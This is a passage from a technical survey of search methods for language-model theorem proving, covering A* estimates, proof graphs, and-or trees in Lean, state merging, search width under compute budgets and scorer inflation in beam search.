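*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) applies A\* to puzzles like the one about the cow and the lion. Each entry in the queue is a single statement. The path cost is proof depth, which is 0 for a given statement and one more than the depth of the deepest premise for a derived one. The search stops when it takes the goal out of the queue. If it finds a shallower proof of a statement that is still in the queue, it updates that statement's priority.

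Opedal and colleagues get an admissible estimate by assuming that each rule needs only one of its conditions. In the cow puzzle, the lion is nice if the cow visits it and something visits the cow. Under this assumption, either condition is enough, so "the cow is rough" is two steps away from the goal. No rule leads from "the cow is cold" to the goal, so its estimated distance is infinite and the search never expands it. Dropping conditions can't make a proof longer, so the estimate is never too high.

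On ProofWriter, this estimate guided the search about as well as the exact remaining cost. It saved little on DeepRD, a synthetic dataset with deeper proofs and more branches.

Opedal and colleagues then wrote out these searches in English and trained small language models to generate such text. On ProofWriter puzzles with proofs at least three steps deep, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct proofs from almost zero to as much as 93.5%. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, given only examples in its prompt, got 79.6%. On DeepRD, models trained on searches that used the exact remaining cost did poorly, and those trained on Dijkstra's algorithm were the most accurate. A search with a perfect estimate goes almost straight to the goal, so the record of that search may not teach a model how to choose a direction.

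Their estimate works only when a program can read the rules. If a language model writes the estimate as code, someone still has to show that it is admissible. *LeanPlan* (2026) does this for planning problems, not theorem proving, by having Lean check a proof of admissibility for the same function that the search runs.

#### Estimates without a guarantee

No such formula exists for the remaining cost of a Lean state or of a proof in ordinary English, so systems rely on predictions that can be too high. George and colleagues' search resembles A* but gives little weight to the predicted number of remaining steps. If a tactic's tokens have an average probability of 0.9, twenty remaining tactics should add 2.1 to the cost, but at the search's best setting the prediction can add at most 0.5. A more accurate predictor, exactly right 79.4% of the time instead of 75.8%, raised the share of theorems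 proved from 45.2% to 46.4%.

*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) applies the A* formula to mathematics problems in English. Its estimate is h = 1 − r rather than a distance, where r is a quality score between 0 and 1 that a trained model assigns to the partial solution. When a step raises r, the cost g rises by the same amount.

Under these definitions, a step that improves the quality raises g by as much as it lowers h, so the total stays the same. A step that lowers the quality raises the total by the size of the drop. The search therefore ranks solutions only by the sum of their drops in quality, smallest first. A solution that goes from 0.5 to 0.99 and then to 0.95 ranks behind one that stays at 0.5.

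The system also keeps only the first five partial solutions of each length, regardless of their scores, so the guarantee would fail even with a good estimate. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it still solved 64.4% of a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 51.4% when the scorer picked the best of 64 independent solutions. Caps of 10 and 20 did worse than a cap of five.

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted costs to search for Lean proofs. Its prover, a language model agent, splits a theorem into smaller goals. A partial proof's score combines the actual costs of its proved parts with the predicted costs of its open goals.

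The right priority for a partial proof depends on what the user wants to minimize. If the user wants a short proof, the length of the text already written counts, because that text will be part of the result. If the user wants a search that uses little compute, only the predicted remaining compute matters, because the choice of which partial proof to expand next doesn't change the compute already used.

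To predict the cost of proving a goal, a language model reads the goal and picks one of seven price bands, from $0.016 to $0.512. LEVER corrects the prediction as it learns what attempts actually cost:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{n\log V_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log v_i}{n+k}.$$

Here $V_0$ is the model's prediction, $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the costs of the k attempts so far, and n is the number of attempts the prediction counts for. The new estimate is $e^{\hat\mu}$. For example, if n is 1, the prediction is $0.10 and one attempt has cost $0.40, the estimate becomes $0.20.

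Jain and colleagues proved in Lean that the scores are exact when the predictions are exact, but real predictions are not. One of their experiments also shows that an admissible estimate, meaning one that is never too high, can still guide the search badly. They wanted proofs that cite few results from outside the theorem's subject, and at first they estimated zero such citations for every open goal. This estimate is admissible, but it made every fresh start look better than the work already done, so the search kept starting again. They replaced zero with a constant of 4.

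With a budget of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3% of 80 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, while an agent using the same model in one long conversation solved 80.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to shorter conversations, since LEVER works on each smaller goal separately and reads less than half as much text. They report that the predictions rarely saved money by ruling out a plan early, so most of the gain probably comes from splitting up the theorem.

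## Proofs that branch: shared statements and several open goals

The searches described so far treat a partial proof as a single path of steps, but many proofs branch. The same statement can follow from several sets of premises, and one tactic can leave several goals that all need proofs. A search over paths repeats work in both cases.

Suppose a tactic leaves two unrelated goals. Each has one proof, five tactics long, and at every state Lean accepts two tactics, to which the policy assigns equal probability. A best-first search over whole proof states needs ten more tactics to finish. Before finishing, it expands every state up to eight tactics deep, so it needs at least 512 expansions in total. Searching each goal on its own takes at most 31 expansions, or 62 for both. The search over whole states is slower because it keeps extending every wrong attempt at the first goal while it works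 on the second.

In English proofs, the waste occurs when two partial proofs derive the same lemma in different ways. The policy then generates the steps after the lemma separately for each proof.

### The proof graph in NLProofS

Yang and colleagues avoid this repetition by storing all the steps that NLProofS finds in one graph. It contains the given statements, the conclusions drawn so far, the goal, and a node for each step, which links premises to a conclusion. Each sentence appears once, and each conclusion keeps a single derivation, the best one found so far. The search works like this:

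1. The policy writes a proof greedily, and this proof becomes the first graph.
2. The search samples from the graph a partial proof that it hasn't tried before.
3. The policy generates several next steps for that partial proof. Each step's score is the average of the policy's and the verifier's scores.
4. The search gives each step's conclusion a score by the minimum rule, which takes the lowest of the step's own score and the scores of its premises. A new conclusion enters the graph. If the conclusion is already there with a lower score, the new derivation replaces the old one. Otherwise the step changes nothing.
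5. When a conclusion's score changes, the search recalculates the score of everything that depends on it.
6. The search repeats steps 2 to 5 until a round changes nothing. It then returns the goal with all the steps that lead to it.

Suppose the greedy proof for the cow puzzle derives the lemma "the cow visits the lion" but cites the wrong rule, and this step scores 0.7. The next step uses the lemma to conclude that the lion is nice, and scores 0.9. Given statements score 1, so the goal scores min(0.9, 0.7, 1, 1) = 0.7. In a later round, the policy derives the lemma from the right rule, and that step scores 0.95. The table shows how the scores change from there.

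| Step found | Lemma | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy proof | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lemma derived by a step of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Lemma derived by a step of 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Goal derived from the lemma by a step of 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The goal's score rises from 0.7 to 0.9 without another call to the policy for the last step. In a beam or a queue, the proof with the better lemma would be a separate partial proof, and the policy would have to write its last step again. In the third row, the lemma's score improves but the goal's does not, because the goal's own step, at 0.9, is now the weakest.

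This search chooses the next partial proof at random. It goes through the conclusions from last to first and includes each with probability 0.5, together with everything it depends on. In a chain of three conclusions leading to the goal, it keeps all three half the time, the first two a quarter of the time, and the first alone an eighth of the time. In the remaining eighth, it starts again from the given statements. It therefore works mostly near the end of the proof. The search has no priority queue, since scores don't affect which partial proof comes next, and no fixed beam, since the graph can keep growing. The policy receives a partial proof rather than the whole graph because Yang and colleagues trained it on partial proofs, which are trees.

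The search ends after one round without a change, even if many partial proofs remain untried. On average, NLProofS took only about twice as long as writing the greedy proof, which suggests that it often stops after a few rounds. However, a true but useless conclusion such as "the cow is cold" counts as a change and keeps the search going. A paraphrase of an existing lemma would too, because it is a new sentence.

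Replacing a lemma's derivation could make a proof circular if the new derivation used a consequence of the lemma. Yang and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the minimum rule, because a conclusion never scores higher than a statement it depends on. A derivation of the lemma from its own consequence therefore can't beat the lemma's current score. A product of scores would also prevent circularity, but an average would not. With an average, a lemma at 0.7 and a step at 0.99 would give a conclusion at about 0.85, and another step at 0.99 could then derive the lemma again with a score of about 0.92.

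A search that keeps only one derivation can also discard one that would later score higher. Suppose the lemma scores 0.7 and the policy generates a second derivation from a step that scores 0.95 and a premise that scores 0.6. This derivation scores 0.6, so the search discards it. If a later round raises the premise's score to 0.99, the derivation would score 0.95, but the search can use it only if the policy generates it again.

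### Splitting a Lean state into goals

In Lean, tactics create the branches. Suppose we want to prove `nice ∧ visits` (the lion is nice and the cow visits it) from the same assumptions as before. The tactic `constructor` splits the statement into two goals.

```
nice ∧ visits
└─ constructor
   ├─ nice
   │  ├─ apply h4 → visits   (the same goal as below)
   │  └─ apply h5 → cold     (dead end)
   └─ visits
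      └─ apply h3 → rough
         └─ exact h1 → no goals left
```

The search forms an and-or tree. Each goal is an "or" node, which needs only one successful tactic. Each tactic leads to an "and" node, which is solved only when all the goals the tactic leaves are proved, or at once if it leaves none. As Jain and colleagues define it, a finished proof includes one tactic at every "or" node and all the goals at every "and" node.

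The example also shows how goals can share a proof. After `apply h4`, the first goal becomes `visits`, which is also the second goal, so a search that stores goals separately proves `visits` only once. If the policy proposes the right tactic every time, this search needs four expansions. A search over whole states needs six, because it expands the initial state and then [`nice`, `visits`], [`visits`, `visits`], [`rough`, `visits`], [`visits`] and [`rough`]. The finished Lean proof still contains the argument for `visits` twice.

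*LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) presents a tool that splits states in this way. One example is proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Each number is either zero or one more than another number, so considering all the cases leaves four goals. Tactics usually act on the first goal in a state, so a search over whole states can't begin the fourth until it has closed the other three. If a tactic leaves a fourth goal that has no proof, the work on the others is wasted. Splitting lets the search take the goals in any order or in parallel, and it gives the policy a shorter input.

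Kripner and colleagues also converted existing proofs into this form, so that models can train on single goals. The converted set contains 74,706 proofs from mathlib and 26,201 from a collection written by DeepSeek-Prover-V1. The conversion failed for 23.0% of the mathlib proofs and 4.7% of the others.

Their experiment tested whether the policy benefits from receiving the proof state. Llemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, made ten attempts at each miniF2F test problem, each a single sequence of up to 25 sampled tactics. It solved 18.36% of the problems when it received the state after every tactic, and 5.32% when it did not. Writing the whole proof at once solved 9.59%. No attempt went back to an earlier state to try a second tactic, so the figures don't measure how much splitting helps a search.

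Splitting a proof into branches makes it harder to check. An existing interface to Lean accepted 12 false proofs of miniF2F problems found by Kripner and colleagues' prover, because it did not run Lean's full check on each tactic's result. A newer version checks the whole proof after every tactic, but it rejects correct proofs that branch, because the other branches are still unfinished. LeanTree checks only the part that the latest tactic added. Lean then checks every proof the prover finds as a whole, in the ordinary way.

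There are also reasons to keep whole states. According to *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), and-or trees make it hard to track which branches still need proofs after several tactics in a row, and they differ from how Isabelle and Lean store goals internally. Its prover runs short searches over whole states and uses an and-or structure to organise the larger parts of a proof.

### Goals that share an unknown

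Some goals can't be proved independently. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number between 2 and 5, and Lean lets a prover postpone choosing it. In an example from Kripner and colleagues, applying the transitivity of ≤ leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a metavariable, a placeholder for the missing number. If the search treated these goals as independent, it could prove the first with ?m = 7 and the second with ?m = 1, but the full proof needs the same number in both.

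LeanTree therefore keeps goals that share an unknown in one state, as do *Aristotle* and NanoProof, the prover by Kripner and Straka. As long as the unknown is open, the search can't work on the goals in parallel or reuse a proof of one of them elsewhere. Once a tactic sets ?m to 3, the goals 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 are independent and the search can split the state. *Zippy* (2025), a framework for proof search in Isabelle, groups goals into independent clusters because an exhaustive search would otherwise try unrelated goals in every order and reach equivalent states each time.

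The order in which a prover works on goals matters more when they share an unknown. *Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa et al., 2026) gives the example of a state with two goals, to find a number ?x and to prove that ?x ≥ 2. Any number closes the first goal, but choosing 0 makes the second impossible to prove. If the prover starts with the inequality, it can apply the rule that every number is at least as large as itself, which sets ?x to 2 and closes both goals. The paper's prover works first on goals that mention an unknown.

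Avoiding unknowns altogether would be a poor solution. To prove that a function converges, for example, the prover has to supply a small distance δ, but it usually can't tell how small until it has worked through the rest of the argument.

Aniva and colleagues measure the difficulty by counting how many goals are tied together. Most of the library theorems they broke down into small steps had low counts, so tied goals may be a limited problem in practice. However, they could break down only about 58% of the theorems they tried, and they may have failed more often where many goals were tied together.

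### Scoring an and-or tree

An and-or tree needs a rule for scoring a tactic that leaves several goals. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues used a product in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), an early system for several proof languages, including Lean. Their critic, a value function, estimates the probability that a goal is provable. The search repeats three stages:

- **Selection.** Starting at the theorem, the search picks the most promising tactic at each goal, weighing the policy's probability against the results so far. It then continues into all the goals that the tactic leaves, so it selects a whole partial proof tree instead of one path.
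- **Expansion.** The policy proposes tactics for every unfinished goal at the ends of that tree.
- **Back-propagation.** A solved goal has the value 1, a goal where every tactic failed has 0, and any other gets the critic's estimate. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of the goals that its chosen tactic leaves.

In Lample and colleagues' illustration, the chosen tactic leaves two goals. The first leads to a solved goal, which has a value of 1, and another with a value of 0.1, so its value is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The second leads to a single goal with a value of 0.4, so its value is also 0.4. The theorem's value in this round is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The tactic had one earlier visit with a value of 0.5, so its average falls to (0.5 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.27, and the search becomes less likely to choose it again.

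The product assumes that the goals are independent. If two goals depend on the same difficult lemma, each goal and the pair together might have a 0.5 chance of success, but the product gives 0.25. The critic's estimates were still useful. When Lample and colleagues replaced them with a constant 0.5, the share of test theorems proved in Metamath, another proof language, fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. In Lean, the full system solved 41.0% of miniF2F's test problems with 64 attempts per problem.

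A recent prover solves 79.9% of problems with 32 attempts. *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model for an AND/OR search that runs inside Lean. Its value function estimates how many tactics a goal still needs, and an AND node takes the estimate of its hardest open goal. Jain and colleagues instead add up the estimates for all the goals.

The sum and hardest-goal rules can disagree. Suppose one tactic leaves a single goal that needs six more tactics, and another leaves four goals that need five each. The first tactic ranks higher under the sum rule, at 6 against 20, while the second ranks higher under the hardest-goal rule, at 5 against 6. The sum is the right measure for finding a short proof, but it exaggerates the difference in search effort. If Lean accepts four tactics at every state, an exhaustive search needs up to 1,365 expansions for the single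 goal and 1,364 for the four goals together. With more tactics per state, the four goals take less work than the single one.

Reap and Aristotle try the hardest goal first. Suppose a tactic leaves two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 of being proved, and it takes 100 expansions to prove either one or give up on it. Starting with the easy goal takes 190 expansions on average, because the search usually goes on to the hard one, while starting with the hard goal takes 120.

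Aristotle also tries to prove the negation of each goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false, and the search can drop the tactic that led to it. This would remove a goal such as 7 ≤ 5, but not `cold` in the cow example, because the assumptions neither prove nor refute it.

### Merging identical states

Splitting states into separate goals makes it more likely that different tactics lead to the same goal. For example, [`visits`, `visits`] and [`visits`] are different states, but every goal in both is `visits`. If the search merges identical goals, the tree becomes a graph, and a proof or failure found along one path applies to every path that reaches that goal.

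Provers differ in how they test whether two states are identical. Aristotle requires the goal, the assumptions and the names of local variables to match. Xu (2026), in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted*, ignores names but requires the same assumptions in the same order. Under either test, if the proof of `nice` in the example above first added an unneeded fact to its assumptions, its `visits` would no longer match the other one. Even states that match can behave differently, because a few Lean tactics, such as `aesop`, also depend on information outside the state.

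Reap compares the printed text of states, and only within a limited part of the tree. It discards a tactic that returns to a state already on the current path. If two tactics tried at the same goal lead to the same state, it keeps one branch and adds their weights. Suppose `apply h4` has a probability of 0.3, `refine h4 ?_` has 0.25 and `apply h5` has 0.35. Ranked separately, `apply h5` comes first, but the other two both leave the goal `visits`, so their combined weight of 0.55 puts them above it. Adding the weights corrects the bias against inferences that the policy can write in several ways.

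Reap also adds a tactic's weight each time the policy samples it. This exaggerates the policy's preferences, because the policy samples a likely tactic more often and that tactic also has a larger weight. Aristotle uses only how often the policy samples each tactic.

A merged state may have several priorities, one for each path leading to it. The best-first search in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* keeps the first one, whereas NLProofS passes on every improvement, which takes more bookkeeping. On a graph, one update may have to reach every state, not only those on a single path. Aristotle's developers found that this did not slow their search in practice.

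Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how often paths meet. In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same board, but the rules also depend on castling rights and earlier positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that once the program required all of these to match, merging avoided less than 0.2% of the model's evaluations and made the search about 8% slower.

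Xu's prover, which merges states throughout its search, solved 50.0% of miniF2F's test problems without a language model. Xu did not test it with merging turned off, so it isn't clear how much merging contributed. The prover counts how often a new goal matches an existing one, and anyone adding merging to a search can use the same count to judge whether merging saves enough work to justify the bookkeeping.

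## Choosing the width of the search for a given budget

Every candidate step costs computing time. A search that generates more candidates per state has less time left for deeper states or for another attempt at the theorem. Lean papers measure the total as

$$\text{search budget}=K\times W\times N,$$

where K is the number of attempts per theorem, W is the expansion width and N is the maximum number of expansions in one attempt. BFS-Prover's main test allowed 2,048 × 2 × 600, or about 2.5 million tactics per theorem. InternLM2.5-StepProver, another best-first prover for Lean, had 256 × 32 × 600, or about 4.9 million. These are upper limits, because a prover stops once it has a proof.

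Two searches with the same budget can behave very differently. More attempts help steadily but slowly. When Xin and colleagues went from 64 attempts to 2,048, the share of miniF2F problems solved rose from 64.98% to 70.83%, a little over one percentage point per doubling. A larger width makes the right tactic more likely to be among the candidates, but reduces the depth the search can reach.

### What a candidate costs

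The product counts the tactics that the policy generates. It leaves out calls to a value function, which InternLM2.5-StepProver also makes, and the time Lean needs to run the tactics. The policy can process a proof state once and generate several tactics in a batch, so doubling the width less than doubles its computation, but Lean has to run each tactic separately.

Lai and colleagues give each search 1,800 seconds and run a state's tactics one after another. At a width of 32, 600 expansions produce up to 19,200 tactics, which leaves an average of 94 milliseconds for each, even if the policy takes no time. They stop a tactic after 20 seconds, so 90 tactics that hang would use up the full 1,800 seconds.

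Running tactics in parallel recovers some of this time. When Thakur and colleagues increased the number of processors from 8 to 20, the average proving time fell only from 83.3 to 74.6 seconds, though the prover also solved more problems. More processors do not make the policy generate tactics faster, and a round of beam search can't finish until its slowest tactic does.

Restarting Lean for every candidate tactic takes far longer than running the tactic. Shen and Shi (2026), in *Keep the Proof State Live*, measured this for provers in which a language model writes a proof outline with gaps and the system tries seven standard tactics in each gap. If the system rebuilds the file for every try, Lean spends about 60 seconds loading mathlib and another 18 to 735 seconds rechecking the theorem up to the gap. The tactic itself usually takes between a few milliseconds and half a second.

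Shen and Shi extended the Lean server, the program that normally supplies a text editor with feedback. Their version checks the theorem once, stores the proof state at each gap and gives every tactic its own copy. The copies take little memory because they share the loaded library, which occupies 2 to 4 gigabytes and never changes. Only the open goals, a few kilobytes, need duplicating. If preparing the theorem takes P seconds, a restart takes R seconds and a tactic takes t seconds, then m tries cost about

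$$P+mt\quad\text{instead of}\quad m(R+t).$$

For one number theory problem with 35 tries, the time fell from 2,641 seconds to 133. Across 45 hand-written outlines, the speedup ranged from 5.6 to 50 times, with a median of 9.7, and it grew with the number of tries. Shen and Shi estimate that the number theory problem would have taken about 330 seconds on a server that loads the library only once, as some existing ones do.

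They compared their method with the slowest way of running tactics, on a laptop with only enough memory for two rebuilds at a time. The method proves the same theorems faster, but it needs a modified copy of Lean. A best-first prover that keeps Lean running and returns to stored states already avoids most of the waste. Lai and colleagues' prover must work this way, because at 75 seconds per tactic their 1,800-second budget would cover only 24 tactics.

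When preparing a state is slow and running a tactic is fast, a wide search takes hardly longer than a narrow one. In Shen and Shi's measurements, a tactic took 45 milliseconds on average, so trying seven more in a prepared state adds about a third of a second. When Lean already has the state ready, the tactics account for most of the checking time, so doubling the width nearly doubles that time.

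### Expansion width in Lean

Lai and colleagues ran the same policy at four widths, with one attempt per theorem and 600 expansions. The table shows the share of test problems solved and the spread they report.

| Expansion width | Tactics at most | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,400 | 56.6% ± 1.1 | 13.0% ± 0.8 |
| 8 | 4,800 | 59.5% ± 0.8 | 17.5% ± 0.3 |
| 16 | 9,600 | 59.0% ± 1.1 | 19.4% ± 1.0 |
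| 32 | 19,200 | 57.1% ± 0.4 | 20.8% ± 0.9 |

On miniF2F, the results for widths 8 and 16 are too close to tell which is better. Width 32 solved about six fewer of the 244 problems than width 8, although it could run four times as many tactics. On ProofNet, each increase in width solved more problems. Width 32 solved 3.2 percentage points more than width 8, but the comparison favours width 32, because width 8 could have made 2,400 expansions with the same number of tactics.

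A wide search can do worse because Lai and colleagues rank states by a plain sum of log-probabilities, which favours short paths. Each extra candidate near the start of the proof can therefore push a long path further back in the queue. They also warn that the search can get stuck in the many branches below one high-scoring state. The time limit may also have cut some of the wide searches short.

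They attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to the training data. Most public training data for Lean comes from a collection of competition-style problems that resemble part of miniF2F. On such problems, the policy tends to rank a good tactic near the top, so extra candidates mostly add useless branches. ProofNet's undergraduate problems are less like the training data, so the policy more often ranks the tactic that leads to a proof far down the list.

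A formula from Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, shows how large this effect can be. If a proof needs L tactics, the policy gives the t-th one a probability of $p_t$, and the search samples k tactics at each state along the way, the chance that every needed tactic turns up is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{L}\left[1-(1-p_t)^{k}\right].$$

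For a proof of five tactics, the table compares a familiar problem, where each needed tactic has a probability of 0.6, with an unfamiliar one, where each has a probability of 0.1.

| Tactics sampled per state | Familiar (0.6) | Unfamiliar (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

For the familiar problem, a width of 8 is plenty. For the unfamiliar one, eight attempts at width 4 take as much compute as one attempt at width 32, but together they have only a 4% chance of sampling the whole proof. The formula assumes the search expands every state on the path, which becomes less likely as the width grows with the number of expansions fixed.

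Earlier provers show a similar pattern. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, BFS-Prover at width 2 was eight points ahead of InternLM2.5-StepProver at width 32 on miniF2F, but it solved 12.4% of ProofNet while InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 19.9%. On ProofNet, Lai and colleagues' own policy scored about the same as BFS-Prover when their policy ran at width 4, and about the same as InternLM2.5-StepProver when it ran at width 32. Width therefore seems to have mattered more on ProofNet than the choice among these three policies.

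### Wrong turns and training for the budget

A wrong tactic can cost more than the time needed to run it. If Lean rejects it, the search loses one try. If Lean accepts it and it leads nowhere, the search may explore the branch for a long time before returning. Ousherovitch and Tewari estimate the damage by assuming that each miss uses up κ tries. A budget of B tries for a proof of L tactics is then worth only

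$$L+\frac{B-L}{\kappa}$$

tries. With a proof of 8 tactics, a budget of 256 and κ = 10, that is about 33. A policy that proposes plausible but useless tactics therefore needs a much larger budget than its error rate in Lean would suggest, and widening the search gives it more chances to take a wrong turn.

One proposal is to train the policy for the search budget it will have. Ordinary training gives every tactic in an example proof equal weight. If the search can try eight tactics at each state, a tactic that already has a probability of 0.5 will almost certainly turn up, so further training on it is of little use. The proposed formula gives this tactic a weight of 0.03, and gives one with a probability of 0.05 a weight of 0.83. Policies trained this way proved more theorems than an ordinary policy under all six search strategies tested, and the gain was larger with a budget of 256 than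 with 16. The best width for a model after ordinary training may therefore be wrong for the same model after training for search.

### Shrinking the width as the search proceeds

Lai and colleagues start with a large width and reduce it as the search uses up its expansions. After e of N expansions, the width is

$$W(e)=W_{\min}+(W_{\max}-W_{\min})\cdot\max\!\left(1-\lambda\frac{e}{N},\,0\right),$$

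where λ sets how fast it shrinks. For miniF2F, they start at 16, end at 4 and set λ to 15. With N = 600, the width is 10 after 20 expansions and reaches 4 after 40. For ProofNet they go from 48 to 24 with λ = 2, so the width is 36 after 150 expansions and stays at 24 from the 300th on.

The shrinking width solved 60.7% of miniF2F, against 59.5% for the best fixed width, and 21.2% of ProofNet, against 20.8%. The reported spreads are between 0.6 and 0.9 points, so the first gain is barely larger than the noise and the second is smaller than it. The schedule compares better relative to the number of tactics generated. On miniF2F, it generates at most about 2,650 tactics, a tenth more than a fixed width of 4, but solved 4.2 points more. The forty wide expansions at the start appear to help far more than their share of the budget would suggest.

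The width in this formula depends on how many expansions the search has used, not on the state's depth. If best-first search returns to a state near the start of the proof at its 500th expansion, that state gets only four candidates, even though the search may need a different opening by then. The schedule also still needs tuning, with three numbers to set instead of one, and the two benchmarks needed quite different values.

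*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a Monte Carlo tree search that tracks its remaining token budget. The search stays broad while plenty of the budget is left, then stops widening and extends its most promising branches.

Lai and colleagues also tried setting the width at each state from the policy's confidence. They normalised the candidates' probabilities and dropped the least likely candidates beyond a threshold, but this made little difference. Training a model to predict the best width for each state was impractical because that width depends on the policy and they lacked suitable training data.

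Another of their rules abandons a state once the number of failed tactics exceeds half the width. They had noticed that failed tactics tend to come in batches, probably because the policy's training data contained no similar state. The rule saved a lot of time without reducing the number of proofs. The right threshold depends on the policy. About three quarters of ReProver's tactics failed on miniF2F, and if each tactic failed independently at that rate, this rule would abandon 89% of states at width 8.

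### Beam width and inflated scores

A wider beam also gives the scorer a larger pool to choose from, so a scorer that makes random errors is more likely to overrate at least one bad candidate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* to estimate how wide a beam should be.

They assume that one candidate in a pool of n is right and the others are wrong. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the right candidate's quality is higher by D. The highest of n − 1 wrong scores lies above the average wrong score by about

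$$s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

The right candidate gets no such bonus, because it has only one draw. Once the bonus exceeds D, the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool:

$$n_{\max}=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

This search generates k continuations for each of the k partial solutions in the beam, so each pool has k² candidates. The largest useful beam width is therefore the square root of $n_{\max}$, rounded down.

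| D/s | Largest useful pool | Beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 |

The largest useful pool grows quickly as the scorer improves. Raising D/s from 2.33 to 3, an increase of less than a third, makes the pool more than five times as big. Dalal and colleagues conclude that it is better to improve the scorer than to widen the beam.

#### The test

They tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was the language model's own confidence in the text so far. The other was Math-Shepherd, a model trained to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. The table shows the percentage of questions that three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at each beam width.

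| Model and scorer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, own confidence | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, own confidence | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, own confidence | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, trained scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, trained scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, trained scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

When the model's own confidence was used to score candidates, a wider beam never helped by more than 0.1 points. With the trained scorer, every model improved, and most of the gain came from the first increase, to a width of 2. That width gave Qwen 2.1 of its 3.4 points, Llama 4.2 of its 6.2 and Mistral 8.5 of its 8.9, with four candidates per round instead of the sixteen at width 4. At width 4, each repetition on one subject took about a week on one graphics processor. The standard errors run from 1.0 to 3.7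 points, so the smaller differences between widths may be noise.

#### How far the argument reaches

The experiment supports the advice to improve the scorer first, but it doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s. They inferred from the results that D/s was low for one scorer and at least moderate for the other, and almost any result would have fit some value of D/s.

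The formula is also too pessimistic for small pools, because its expression for the bonus is accurate only when n is very large. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives 2.33 s, but the highest of 15 normal draws is on average only 1.74 s above the mean. With D/s = 2.33, it takes about 60 wrong candidates for the best of them to score as high as the right one on average.

The assumption of a single right candidate matters more. Under it, a pool of one is always right, and widening the search adds only wrong candidates. If instead each sampled candidate has an even chance of being right, and D/s stays at 1, where the formula allows a pool of two, the highest-scoring candidate is right 50% of the time in a pool of one, 63% in a pool of two, 74% in a pool of four and 86% in a pool of sixteen. More candidates always help here, because a higher-scoring candidate is more likely to be right.

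Random noise alone therefore can't explain why Llama and Mistral did worse with wider beams, unless right candidates were as rare as the formula assumes. A model may also systematically assign more confidence to some kinds of wrong step, such as a fluent restatement of the question, than to right ones. The gap D is negative for those steps, and narrowing the beam can't make the scorer useful.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that Mistral got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong solutions had consistently higher scores than the right ones, which they take as evidence of inflation. But a search that keeps the highest scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample, whether its answer is right or wrong. The comparison would also need to include questions that Mistral got wrong at width 1 and right at width 4.

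Their assumption suits some searches better than others. With beam decoding, if the policy ranks the right step first, going from 8 candidates to 32 adds 24 that are probably worse. When the policy samples its candidates, as it did in this experiment, a larger pool contains more right candidates.

Widths of 1 to 4 are too small to show where a good scorer stops helping. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) searches somewhat more widely, with a beam width of 4 and expansion widths of 4, 8 and 12, giving a pool of up to 48 candidates. On two sets of mathematics questions, its new step scorer had a particularly large lead at the larger expansion widths. With 12 continuations per partial solution, it was 4.9% ahead of a scorer trained only on final answers. A weaker scorer, trained on automatically generated labels, did much worse, and its results varied more from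 width to width. These results are consistent with the idea that a better scorer helps more when the pool is larger.

Another way to limit inflation is to remove poor candidates before scoring them. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that does this. It also offers a variant for use when no scorer is reliable, which returns the path with the highest estimated probability under the policy. The proof of this variant's performance needs no assumption about a scorer's accuracy.

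#### Inflated scores in English and in Lean

For a proof in English, an inflated score can decide which proof the search returns. Dalal and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, estimating the inflation from the spread of the scores and subtracting it from the best one. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a pool would leave their order unchanged. The correction could still be useful when a system accepts a proof only above a fixed score, since the best of 50 proofs should need a higher raw score than the best of two.

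An inflated score can waste expansions but can't cause Lean to accept a false proof, so the width affects only how much compute the search uses and how many theorems it proves.

### AlphaGeometry with a much smaller beam

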